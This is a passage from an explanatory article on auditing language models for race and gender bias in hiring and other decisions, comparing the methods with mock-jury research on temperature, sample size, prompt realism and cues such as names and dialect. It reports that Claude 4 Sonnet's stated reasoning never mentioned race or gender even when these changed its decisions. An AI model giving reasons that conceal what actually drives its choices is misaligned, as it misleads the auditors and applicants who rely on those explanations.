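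*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Thinking made judgments more consistent across demographic groups in three of five models and did not make them less consistent in any. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that thinking weakened stereotyped associations in some model families but not in others. These studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Turning thinking on also produces different amounts of reasoning in different models. In the study of moral judgments, the average ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

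A count of disagreements within pairs can also mislead, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the average gap between groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, but 1,421 of these favoured the Black applicant and 1,382 the White one, so the gap was only 0.16 points. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in just 547 pairs, but these split 354 to 193, which produced a gap of 0.67 points. Thinking could make a model more erratic without making it favour either group on average, though individual applicants could still lose interviews because of their names.

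The other setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable answer. At temperature 1 it picks each answer as often as its probability implies. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and consider two résumés:

| | Chance of yes for Emily | Chance of yes for Lakisha | Gap at temperature 1 | Gap at temperature 0 |
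|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé A | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 100 points |
| Résumé B | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 0 points |

Temperature 0 turns a slight preference on résumé A into a certain rejection for Lakisha, and hides a much stronger preference on résumé B. The two distortions may partly cancel across a large set of résumés, but an auditor cannot assume they will. If the employer's software runs at temperature 1, an audit at temperature 0 measures different behavior. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns more generally that an effect size estimated under one configuration may poorly predict the effect size under another.

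### Why 1,200 calls are not 1,200 jurors

An auditor who tests one model is studying one decision-maker, no matter how many times they call it, and the calls often cover only a few cases. Because auditors can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, their samples look much larger than those of jury researchers.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this to an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences. Treating the 40 observations as 40 participants, an error called pseudoreplication, makes results look more precise than they are.

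The size of the error depends on how similar the repeated answers are. Suppose an auditor writes 12 applicant profiles and sends each to the model 100 times. Some profiles are strong and get a yes nearly every time, while others rarely do. So two answers about the same profile tend to be more alike than two answers about different profiles. The correlation between answers about the same profile, ρ, is 0 if the profile makes no difference and 1 if each profile always gets the same answer.

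If each answer has variance σ² and the *m* answers about one profile were independent, their average would have variance σ²/*m*. Correlation adds to this. There are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers, and each adds ρσ² to the variance of their sum. Dividing the total by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, borrows it from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With 100 calls per profile and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 1,200 calls therefore give about as much information as 200 independent ones (1,200 / 5.95).

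Making more calls on the same 12 profiles adds little information. Sending each profile 1,000 times gives 12,000 calls, equivalent to about 236 independent ones, and the maximum for 12 profiles is 12 / 0.05 = 240. Spreading the original 1,200 calls over 120 profiles, with ten calls each, makes them equivalent to about 828. At temperature 0, if the model always gives the same answer to the same profile, ρ is 1 and 1,200 calls on 12 profiles are equivalent to 12.

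A name-swap audit measures the difference between the model's answers for two names. Comparing the names on the same profile removes the correlation that arises because some profiles are stronger than others. But differences from the same profile can still be correlated, because the name may matter a great deal on a borderline profile and not at all on an outstanding one. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each profile and treat those averages as the data. The auditor with 12 profiles then has 12 data points, which more fairly represent the amount of evidence.

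Gao, Jiang and Yan did much the same. They made four pairs of applicants for each job posting, averaged the differences within each posting, and based their standard errors on 6,006 postings rather than 24,024 pairs. This hardly changed their conclusions, because they had used thousands of postings with only four pairs each.

### One model or language models in general

Averaging within profiles gives the right precision for a claim about one model, but a claim about "language models" needs a sample of models, and even the largest audits include few of them.

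The racial gaps for the fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* average −0.58 percentage points, a slight preference for Black names. For those fourteen models and applications of that kind, the average is precise, with a margin of only about 0.1 points either way if the published intervals are combined as though the models' errors were independent. But if the fourteen models are a sample from all language models, the uncertainty has to be estimated from how much they differ from one another. The 95% interval then runs from about −1.2 to +0.05 and just includes zero, despite more than 330,000 pairs of résumés. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, the average is −0.79 and the interval runs from about −1.3 to −0.3, so the conclusion about language models in general depends on whether one model from 2023 belongs in the sample.

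Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since the models are not a random sample and several come from the same developer. Standard corrections for clustering also work badly with so few clusters. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 clusters, and notes that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Agreement between models can still support a broader claim about the direction of bias. Wang and colleagues tested 20 assistants from many developers. All 20 favoured women over otherwise identical men, and 18 favoured Black candidates over White ones. This is good evidence of a common tendency in American hiring tests that state race and gender outright, but the tendency may not hold for other groups and countries. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* found better outcomes for Chinese- and Caucasian-associated men than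 for Malay- and Indian-associated women.

An employer rarely needs to know about language models in general. A company that screens applicants with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct should worry about that model's three-point gap, regardless of the average for the other thirteen models.

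## What the decider reads: trial summaries and short prompts

An auditor who tests the right model may still give it too little information. Real jurors may sit through days of testimony, while more than half of the simulations Bornstein counted presented the trial in writing. Critics of jury research object that a page of text is not a trial. The same objection applies to a prompt like the one about Emily Walsh, which has a few short sentences in place of a full résumé, a job description and a pile of competing applications.

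### Reading a trial and watching one

Bornstein found 11 published studies that directly compared ways of presenting a trial, from live performances to brief written summaries. The medium changed overall verdicts in only three of them, and not always in the same direction. In a trial over a stolen vehicle, people convicted more often when they heard or watched the case than when they read it. In the murder trial used by Bermant and colleagues, people who listened to an audiotape convicted less often than people who read a summary or transcript. In the third study, also of a murder trial, videotape produced more convictions than a transcript, so the type of case alone doesn't explain the difference.

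Only one of the 11 studies found that the medium changed the effect of another variable. In a civil negligence case, people who watched videotaped testimony sided with the plaintiff more often when there was one character witness than when there were two or four. The number of witnesses made no difference among people who watched a video of someone reading the same testimony aloud.

Researchers have also repeated whole experiments in a second medium, usually with the same result. In one experiment Bornstein describes, people watched a 50-minute videotaped drug trial and found a 21-year-old witness less credible than a 74-year-old or an 8-year-old. People who read a 15-page transcript of the same trial showed the same pattern.

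The length of the simulated trial may also matter little. In *Laboratory simulation and bias in the study of juror behavior*, Kramer and Kerr (1989) reported the pretrial publicity experiment that Bornstein and McCabe mention, which tested whether simple simulations exaggerate the effects being studied. The publicity had a similar effect on their 529 undergraduates whether the trial was short or long.

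These results are reassuring, but they come from only 11 comparisons in a field with several hundred studies. In one of the 11, community members watched a live trial and students later watched it on videotape. The two groups' verdicts did not differ, but the type of juror and the medium could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Bornstein also notes that no experiment had varied the two independently. Most of these studies changed how people received the evidence much more than what they had to decide, whereas making a hiring prompt more realistic often changes the decision itself.

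### Adding a company and a shortage of interviews

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details to a prompt can create a gap between groups that does not appear with a simpler prompt. They began with two existing kinds of test, one using short made-up cases from Tamkin and colleagues and the other using 111 real résumés from people in information technology. The prompt told the model to act as a candidate screening agent and decide whether to interview the person. Names and pronouns suggested that the person was a Black or White man or woman.

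Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal trouble and told the model neither to penalise disadvantaged groups nor to favour them. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a several-paragraph statement about fair hiring. The main results are averages over all four.

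Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include. They named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, gave the job's location, and pasted in a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also said that the company receives more than 200 applications, can interview only 10 people, and wants only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (Ten out of 200 is 5%, so the instruction is slightly inconsistent.)

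With the simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The Meta details created racial gaps in all four of the open models tested (models that anyone can download). Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. Across all the tests, gaps were as large as 12 points, and up to 15 with particular anti-bias instructions. Every gap that realistic details produced favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

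Meta's careers page says the company wants people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups, but gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from Palantir, a data analysis company.

The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap that the Meta details had produced. Adding the top-10% rule brought the gap back. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this comparison. With a less strict rule of 20 interviews for 200 applicants, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of candidates, and its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. An audit that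 used only the stricter rule could have missed this difference, because interview rates can't differ much between groups when a model rejects almost everyone.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One résumé described a long military career in IT. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it wrote that he lacked experience at modern technology companies and rejected him.

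#### How much of the gap comes from stricter selection?

The realistic prompts also made the open models more selective, so part of the change in percentage points may be a matter of scale. These are the average acceptance rates that Karvonen and Marks report:

| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% |
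| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% |

If a model accepts 95% of candidates and the two groups are the same size, their acceptance rates can differ by at most 10 points.

Suppose Mistral's two acceptance rates correspond to its gaps of 2 and 11 points. The simple prompt then gives interview rates of about 88% and 86%, an odds ratio of 1.2. The realistic prompt gives about 45% and 34%, an odds ratio of 1.6. If the odds ratio had stayed at 1.2, the gap at the lower acceptance rate would have been about 4 points. On these assumptions, stricter selection explains only about two of the nine extra points, and the rest reflects a stronger preference.

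#### The college test

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added a line to each saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White. The researchers chose colleges that were broadly comparable in academic standing and location. With the Meta details included, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and a separate one with General Motors details and the top-10% rule.

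A college can suggest prestige as well as race, so the researchers looked for evidence inside the models. A model represents text as lists of numbers, and the difference between the average lists for two groups gives a "direction" that roughly separates them. The researchers calculated the directions for race and gender from a different set of made-up cases, then set every application to the neutral midpoint along each direction. This usually reduced the college gap to below 2.5 points, which suggests that the models had been responding at least partly to race.

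The anti-bias instructions worked well in the simple setting but failed with realistic details, which matters to anyone who relies on them. A Japanese hiring audit, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), also found that telling models to ignore gender did not reduce a preference for women in any of five models. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of that preference.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that most of even the more realistic prompts had no detailed job description. Adding one might reduce the gaps between groups by giving the model more relevant information, or it might change them in some other way.

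### Audits in which context or real text mattered less

Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teaching applications is the best evidence that a contrast can persist when the context changes. Eight models read each application file with the job requirements, wrote a summary and gave ratings from 1 to 5. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary by the study's funder, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, covers 11 models and describes the differences as often only a few percentage points.

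Gaebler and colleagues then varied the materials. They left out the interview transcripts. They replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. They reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back. They also added an instruction to follow federal guidance on employment discrimination. The gaps varied a little, but in many cases by no more than chance would explain. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the gaps come from developers' efforts to correct bias after a model's initial training.

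This doesn't contradict the results for Meta and General Motors. Gaebler and colleagues ran these checks on only one model, GPT-3.5, and none of the checks limited the number of interviews. They also measured an average rating, which may barely change when a hiring rule changes who gets an interview.

GPT-3.5 may also be less consistent than these checks suggest. It favoured minority candidates for the teaching jobs, but in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with White names. The two audits used different names, jobs and questions, and may have used different versions of the model, so it is impossible to tell which difference reversed the result. Still, a result that is stable within one audit can change in another.

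#### Can made-up sentences stand in for real ones?

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, asked whether made-up text produces the same biases as real text. They used sentences that contained the evidence for the right answer and changed only the named politician, country, company or other organisation. If a sentence says that X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, the model should label X "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. The researchers scored each name by how much it shifted the model's answers towards a good or bad label.

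To check the method, they took real sentences from news reports, social media, financial texts and fact-checked statements, and generated new sentences for the same tasks. They then compared the scores each name received in the two sets. For the two versions of Llama-3-70B that they highlight, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

These correlations are high, but they don't show that the biases were the same size. If three companies scored −1, 0 and 1 on made-up text and −3, 0 and 3 on real text, the correlation would be 1 even though every bias had tripled. Elbouanani and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to rewrite real sentences that contained revealing details, which made them less authentic, and they note that the effect of longer documents remains unclear. A model may also have learned the reputations of well-known politicians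 and companies, whereas an applicant called Emily Walsh has no such reputation. The results therefore support using made-up sentences to find out which public names a model favours, but they are much weaker evidence about résumé screening.

#### A comparison with court records

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared made-up criminal cases with cases based on real records. Their benchmark contains 3,000 vignettes in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. They measured the flip rate, the share of paired cases in which changing an irrelevant detail changed the decision. The real records came from data collected by the news organisation ProPublica on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. From these they wrote 300 vignettes with actual charges, ages and numbers of prior offences, including 200 that tested names or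 race.

Changing the name or race altered 7.5% of decisions in the COMPAS cases and 3.7% in the made-up criminal cases. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that their benchmark therefore gives a conservative estimate of bias in real cases. But, as they acknowledge, the 7.5% comes from GPT-5.2 alone, while the 3.7% pools 11 models. GPT-5.2 judged only about ten of the made-up criminal cases in this category, too few for a fair comparison.

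The difference could also be noise. To estimate the noise floor, the researchers changed punctuation or swapped in synonyms, which should not affect decisions. About 5% of the decisions changed, a rate inside the 95% interval for the COMPAS cases (4.6% to 12.0%). A flip rate also doesn't show which group benefited.

Basu and Chakraborty give a second argument that their vignettes are realistic. They compared the facts their method extracts from each case, such as debts or previous convictions, with the inputs of ten open-source decision systems, and found at least 80% overlap in every field. This supports the vignettes' ecological validity, but it doesn't show that changing a name would have the same effect in one of those systems as in a vignette.

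### Does a short answer predict longer writing?

Realism also concerns what the model has to produce. *Bias in Language Models* compared a short test with the longer bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises. In the short test, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word would be male, such as "he", or female, such as "she". They used 20 occupations dominated by women and 20 dominated by men, and usually generated 30 texts per occupation and task.

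They scored each task in three ways, starting from the difference between the share of male and female results for each occupation:

- Neutrality is the average size of this difference, ignoring its direction.
- Skew is the average difference with its direction, so it shows whether the model favours men or women overall.
- Stereotype is the average difference between results that match an occupation's usual gender and results that do not.

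A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, and treated the other occupations the same way, would score 1 for neutrality and stereotype but 0 for skew, so a single bias score can miss an obvious problem.

The researchers ranked seven models on the short test and on each longer task. Across the three measures and three tasks, the nine rank correlations averaged only 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. But with seven models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.4 when there is no true relationship. The study is good evidence against relying on the short test to choose a model, but a moderate relationship between the short test and any one longer task is still possible.

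Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another either. Across nine models this time, the average correlations were 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. A publisher of children's books therefore shouldn't choose a model on the basis of how unbiased its user profiles are. *Bias in Language Models* makes a similar point about its own tests, warning that an English teacher would need to check the exact use they had in mind.

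### Length, authenticity and task constraints

"More realistic" can mean that a prompt is longer, that its contents come from real life, or that it imposes the same rules and limits as the real decision. An auditor can change any of these without the others. For example, an auditor can make up a long résumé, or use a real one without limiting the number of interviews.

There is little evidence that length by itself changes the contrast between groups. Removing the interview transcripts made the teaching applications much shorter, but GPT-3.5 still showed moderate gaps. Even a very short addition can have a large effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added brief hints to three sets of forced choices. The hints shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with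 1 to 2.5 points when the researchers simply reran the prompts.

In an extreme case, a DeepSeek model chose one age group 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what a thoughtful AI assistant would prefer changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. These sentences were meant to steer the model, and few employers would put them in a hiring prompt. But they show that a prompt's length poorly predicts how much it will change the answers.

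The evidence on whether authentic text changes an audit's results is mixed. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar patterns in real and made-up sentences, and the COMPAS comparison is too weak to settle the question. Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap in their simple setting, which included real résumés. Using real applications is sensible for other reasons, such as a realistic mix of qualifications, but it does not guarantee that an audit will find a gap that exists in practice.

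The evidence is strongest for task constraints. The top-10% rule is only a few sentences long, and it restored a racial gap that had disappeared when the models explained their answers. The Meta details are harder to interpret because they added length, authentic text and information about the employer at once. A useful control would be an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as the history of the company's office building. If that produced the same gap, the content of the careers page would not be the cause.

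### Why the jury evidence does not settle the question for models

The jury studies mostly tested whether people reach different verdicts when they read a case instead of watching it. The closest test for a model would present the same application as typed text, as a scanned document and as a recorded interview. Gaebler and colleagues had videos of the candidates but converted them to transcripts, so they did not make this comparison. The top-10% rule instead changes how good a candidate has to be. Its closest counterpart in a jury study would be a change in the standard of proof, and a finding that videotape makes little difference is not evidence about the effect of such a change.

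People may also need less context than models do. Someone who reads a two-page murder case already knows roughly what a trial is and that a guilty verdict could send a person to prison, so a fuller version may not help them understand the task much better. A language model has also learned a lot about trials and hiring, but the large effects of single sentences suggest that how it applies this knowledge can depend heavily on the prompt.

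Mock jurors also react differently to the same phrase, so a study's result depends less on any one person's reaction. Some may become harsher and others more lenient, leaving the average little changed. An employer that screens every applicant with one model and one prompt gets no such averaging. If the words "top 10%" make that model favour one group, they can affect the whole applicant pool, and an audit that leaves those words out may miss the effect.

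## What signals race or gender: names, labels and dialect

A name-swap audit changes only the name in a prompt, so what the auditor can conclude about race depends on what that name conveys to the model. Mock jury researchers have the same problem, because their participants learn a defendant's race from a word, a photograph or a name, and each of these can also convey things other than race.

### Words, photographs and names in mock trials

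The simplest way to signal race is to state it. Sommers and Ellsworth (2009), in *'Race Salience' in Juror Decision-making*, describe their experiments with short written trials. Every participant learned the race of the defendant and the victim, and the researchers checked that participants had taken this in. A label can affect verdicts even when jurors can see the defendant. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes an experiment with a videotaped confession by a suspect of ambiguous race. Jurors who were told that the suspect was Arab American convicted more often than those who believed the suspect was White, and rated the confession as more voluntary. Everyone saw and heard the same suspect, so the label is the likely cause.

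Showing mock jurors a photograph is closer to a real trial, where jurors almost always see the defendant, but two faces rarely differ in race alone. Faces of the same race can also lead to different outcomes. Sommers and Ellsworth cite an analysis of real death penalty cases in Philadelphia with Black defendants. When the victim was White, juries more often sentenced defendants to death if their faces looked more stereotypically Black.

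Participants can also miss a cue. Schweitzer and Lewerenz (2025), in *The Role of Stereotypes in Jurors' Indian Status Determinations and Guilt Decisions*, studied federal cases in which the jury must decide whether the defendant is legally an Indian. Their 825 mock jurors followed a 27-minute trial summary about an assault. The lawyers called the defendant Black Coyote, George McDaniel or just "the defendant", and jurors saw a more stereotypical photograph, a less stereotypical one or none. Lawyers in the named versions used the name 61 times, yet neither name nor photograph predicted whether jurors judged the man to be legally an Indian. When asked about his race, 40% of those who saw the more stereotypical photograph chose American Indian, compared with 26.6% for the less stereotypical one, so most jurors missed the intended signal even with the more stereotypical photograph. In a study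 like this, equal verdicts could mean that jurors are unbiased or that they never noticed the defendant's race.

### What the jury studies found on average

Individual studies of race disagree, and so did the first two meta-analyses. Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005), in *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making*, tried to resolve this by defining bias as mock jurors treating defendants of another race differently from defendants of their own. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, report that the analysis of verdicts covered 34 studies and 7,397 participants.

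Hunt (2015), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Culture in Jury Decision Making*, reports that the effect was small, with *d* = 0.09 for verdicts and 0.18 for recommended sentences, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. A common conversion multiplies *d* by π/√3 to get the log odds ratio, so 0.09 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.18. At that ratio, if jurors convicted 50% of defendants of their own race, they would convict about 54% of defendants of other races.

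Bias was stronger among Black participants than among White participants. It was also stronger when participants rated guilt on a scale instead of choosing between guilty and not guilty, and when they received no instructions from a judge. In 2017 the journal published a correction to *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making* because the appendices contained wrong values and reversed signs.

Hunt also reports a later meta-analysis by Devine and Caughlin. White jurors were harsher on Latino defendants than on White ones (*d* = 0.22), and Black jurors were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones (*d* = 0.26), but White jurors did not treat Black and White defendants significantly differently. Hunt warns against reading too much into these averages, because many of the pooled studies deliberately included conditions meant to increase or reduce bias.

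In an experiment by Sommers and Ellsworth, White participants who read about a domestic assault convicted a Black defendant more often than a White one. The difference was no longer significant when the defendant had used racially charged language during the assault. Participants knew the defendant's race in both versions, so the effect of the same cue depended on the rest of the case, and an average across cases can mislead. Hunt suggests that White participants guard against seeming prejudiced when race is prominent. Whether an obvious cue also reveals an audit's purpose to a model is a separate question. Several studies in Hunt's review also found more bias against Latino defendants when they were poor.

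### When dialect and a label give opposite results

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent demonstration that an indirect cue can reverse the result of an explicit label in language models. The researchers adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and looked at which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". These prompts never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly.

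| Model | Top adjectives when the prompt named African Americans | Top adjectives for speakers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Auditors who used only the label would have concluded that GPT-4 described Black people favourably. In hypothetical decisions, models also assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, and more often favoured convicting them and sentencing them to death.

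Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of African American English, such as "be" for habitual actions or "finna" for the near future, each evoked the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. They also tested whether a model might simply associate any non-standard grammar with ignorance, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against all departures from standard English adequately explained the results.

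Hofmann and colleagues call this covert racism and argue that training with human feedback teaches models to conceal it. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, doubt that the human distinction between explicit and implicit bias carries over to models. They write that a person's explicit associations seem to represent their own beliefs and the implicit ones those of the wider society, but a model learns from the writing of vast numbers of people. Whichever view is right, prompts with a label produced praise and prompts with a dialect produced insults.

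The training data may be one reason. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, tend to give the dialect lower scores.

### Four cues, the same questions

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They used GPT-5.2, which is much newer than GPT-4, and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

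The prompts came from imaginary users asking for advice. Some described symptoms and asked whether to seek medical care, some asked what starting salary to request, and others asked whether the treatment they described was illegal. The model had to answer with yes or no, or with a dollar figure. There were 4,440 medical questions and 5,000 of each other kind, and the researchers added four types of cue to them:

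| Cue | How the model received it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A note in the style of a chatbot's memory | The user's name is Tyrone |
| Label | The same kind of note | The user is a Black male |
| Conversation history | An earlier exchange with someone from the group | A question about fitting an electric motor to a Cadillac |
| Dialect | The question itself, rewritten in African American English | "I done had unexplained weight loss" |

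The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each list for every combination of race and gender. The histories came from two collections of real conversations. In all, the study used 14.8 million prompts.

#### How far the cues agreed

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with a prompt that had no cue. They then calculated how closely the changes from different cues for the same racial group matched:

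| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Histories and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The name lists agree almost perfectly, but this may be mainly because telling the model any first name shifts its answers in much the same way, rather than because the names all convey race. Even the changes produced by Black names and White names had a correlation of about 0.99. The model also received names and labels in the same kind of note, which may explain part of their agreement. Across all the cues, answers for two racial groups signaled by the same type of cue were far more alike (0.98) than answers for one group signaled by different types (0.66).

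A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, though. The correlation would still be 1 if Black names lowered every recommended salary by $1,000 compared with White names. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average outcomes for Black and White users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, outcomes were higher for Black users with at least one cue and lower with another, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. They also found reversals for gender in eight of the nine combinations.

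By one estimate, an audit with a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, and with this many prompts even a tiny gap can be statistically clear. Names usually showed almost no gap, while dialect went against the majority in six of the nine combinations for race.

#### What the models seemed to notice

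Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, but only 9.7% from dialect and 8.6% to 35.6% from a name, depending on the list of names. The rates for names are much lower than the 90% or more that Gaebler and colleagues usually found with job applicants' names. Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name and allowed the answer "unknown", which may account for some of the difference.

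Prompts without a cue were not always neutral. Llama and OLMo2 classified nearly all users in such prompts as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Black users' outcomes were 4% and 8% higher in two of the tasks and 8% lower in the third. The wording itself may have affected the answers without the model inferring race. African American English lowered the prompts' score on a standard measure of reading difficulty, and this score predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The dialect test compared African American English with standard English rather than a distinctively White dialect, which would have introduced differences of region or class.

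The newer evidence supports one part of Hofmann and colleagues' finding, that dialect and labels can lead to different conclusions. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has the same stereotypes as GPT-4, because Tonneau and colleagues tested advice to users, not judgments of their character. An auditor of hiring software also doesn't need to accept a claim as strong as their title. The study undermines the idea that a model has one general "race effect" that any cue will reveal. An audit can still measure how a model responds to names, as long as its conclusion is about names.

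### What one name conveys

Suppose an auditor replaces "Emily Walsh" with "Fatima Hussein" and the share of yes answers falls from 60% to 50%. The new name may suggest that the applicant is Arab or South Asian, that she is Muslim, or that she was born abroad and speaks English as a second language. It may also suggest a different age or social class. Any of these could explain the ten-point drop, so the auditor tries two more names and gets these imaginary results:

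| Name | What it may suggest | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | White, born in an English-speaking country | 60% |
| Fatima Hussein | Arab or South Asian, Muslim, perhaps an immigrant | 50% |
| Agnieszka Nowak | White, Polish, perhaps an immigrant | 51% |
| Christine Khoury | Arab, Christian, perhaps born in an English-speaking country | 59% |

The Polish name does almost as badly as Fatima Hussein, so the model seems to react mainly to foreignness. But perhaps it didn't identify Khoury as an Arab surname, and these results don't rule out an effect of age or class. First names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest when someone was born, and parents of different classes tend to choose different ones.

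A single name may also have quirks, such as belonging to a famous person. Using several names per group averages these out. Suppose the effects of individual names within each group have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With *k* names per group, this variation alone gives the estimated difference between groups a standard error of 4 × √(2/*k*), which is 5.7 points for one name, 1.8 for ten and 0.8 for fifty. Rerunning the same two names thousands of times would not reduce the 5.7-point error.

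Using more names doesn't separate race from class if all the names for one race also suggest a lower class. Before their main experiment, Schweitzer and Lewerenz asked 75 people to rate how well each name matched their idea of an American Indian, and what age, attractiveness, social class and likelihood of a criminal record it suggested. Raters gave the two most stereotypical names, Tall Chief and Black Coyote, a lower social class than each of the three least stereotypical ones. Auditors can use such ratings to choose names that differ clearly in perceived race but little in perceived class or age. Picking the names most strongly associated with each race, as Tonneau and colleagues did, gives a strong signal of race but could also widen the differences in perceived class.

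Published name lists can be based on records of who has each name or on surveys of what people assume about it. Neither shows what a model infers from a name, so auditors could also ask the model directly. The OLMo2 result suggests that its answer may not reveal what affects its decisions. A model's associations also don't always carry over to its decisions. Morehouse and colleagues contrast two studies. In one, models paired men's names with jobs like surgeon and women's with jobs like nurse. In the other, a model gave similar scores to men's and women's résumés of similar quality.

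Testing a second kind of cue can narrow the explanation further. The colleges that Karvonen and Marks used, for example, don't share the quirks of first names. If names and colleges both shift decisions in the same direction, race becomes a more likely explanation than either cue's side effects. If the results differ, averaging them would hide the difference, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, along with the range. The most important cue for a product is the one it will actually receive. Software that screens résumés receives names all the time, while a customer service chatbot may receive far more dialect.

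### Can an audit change only race?

Better names do not answer the more basic objection that nobody can change a person's race and hold everything else fixed. On this view, race is a social category that can't be separated from where people live, which schools they attend, whom they know and how others have treated them. If Emily Walsh had been Black, her résumé might well have been different too. Putting Lakisha's name on Emily's résumé therefore doesn't show what would have happened to a Black Emily, and it leaves out many of the ways race affects people's chances.

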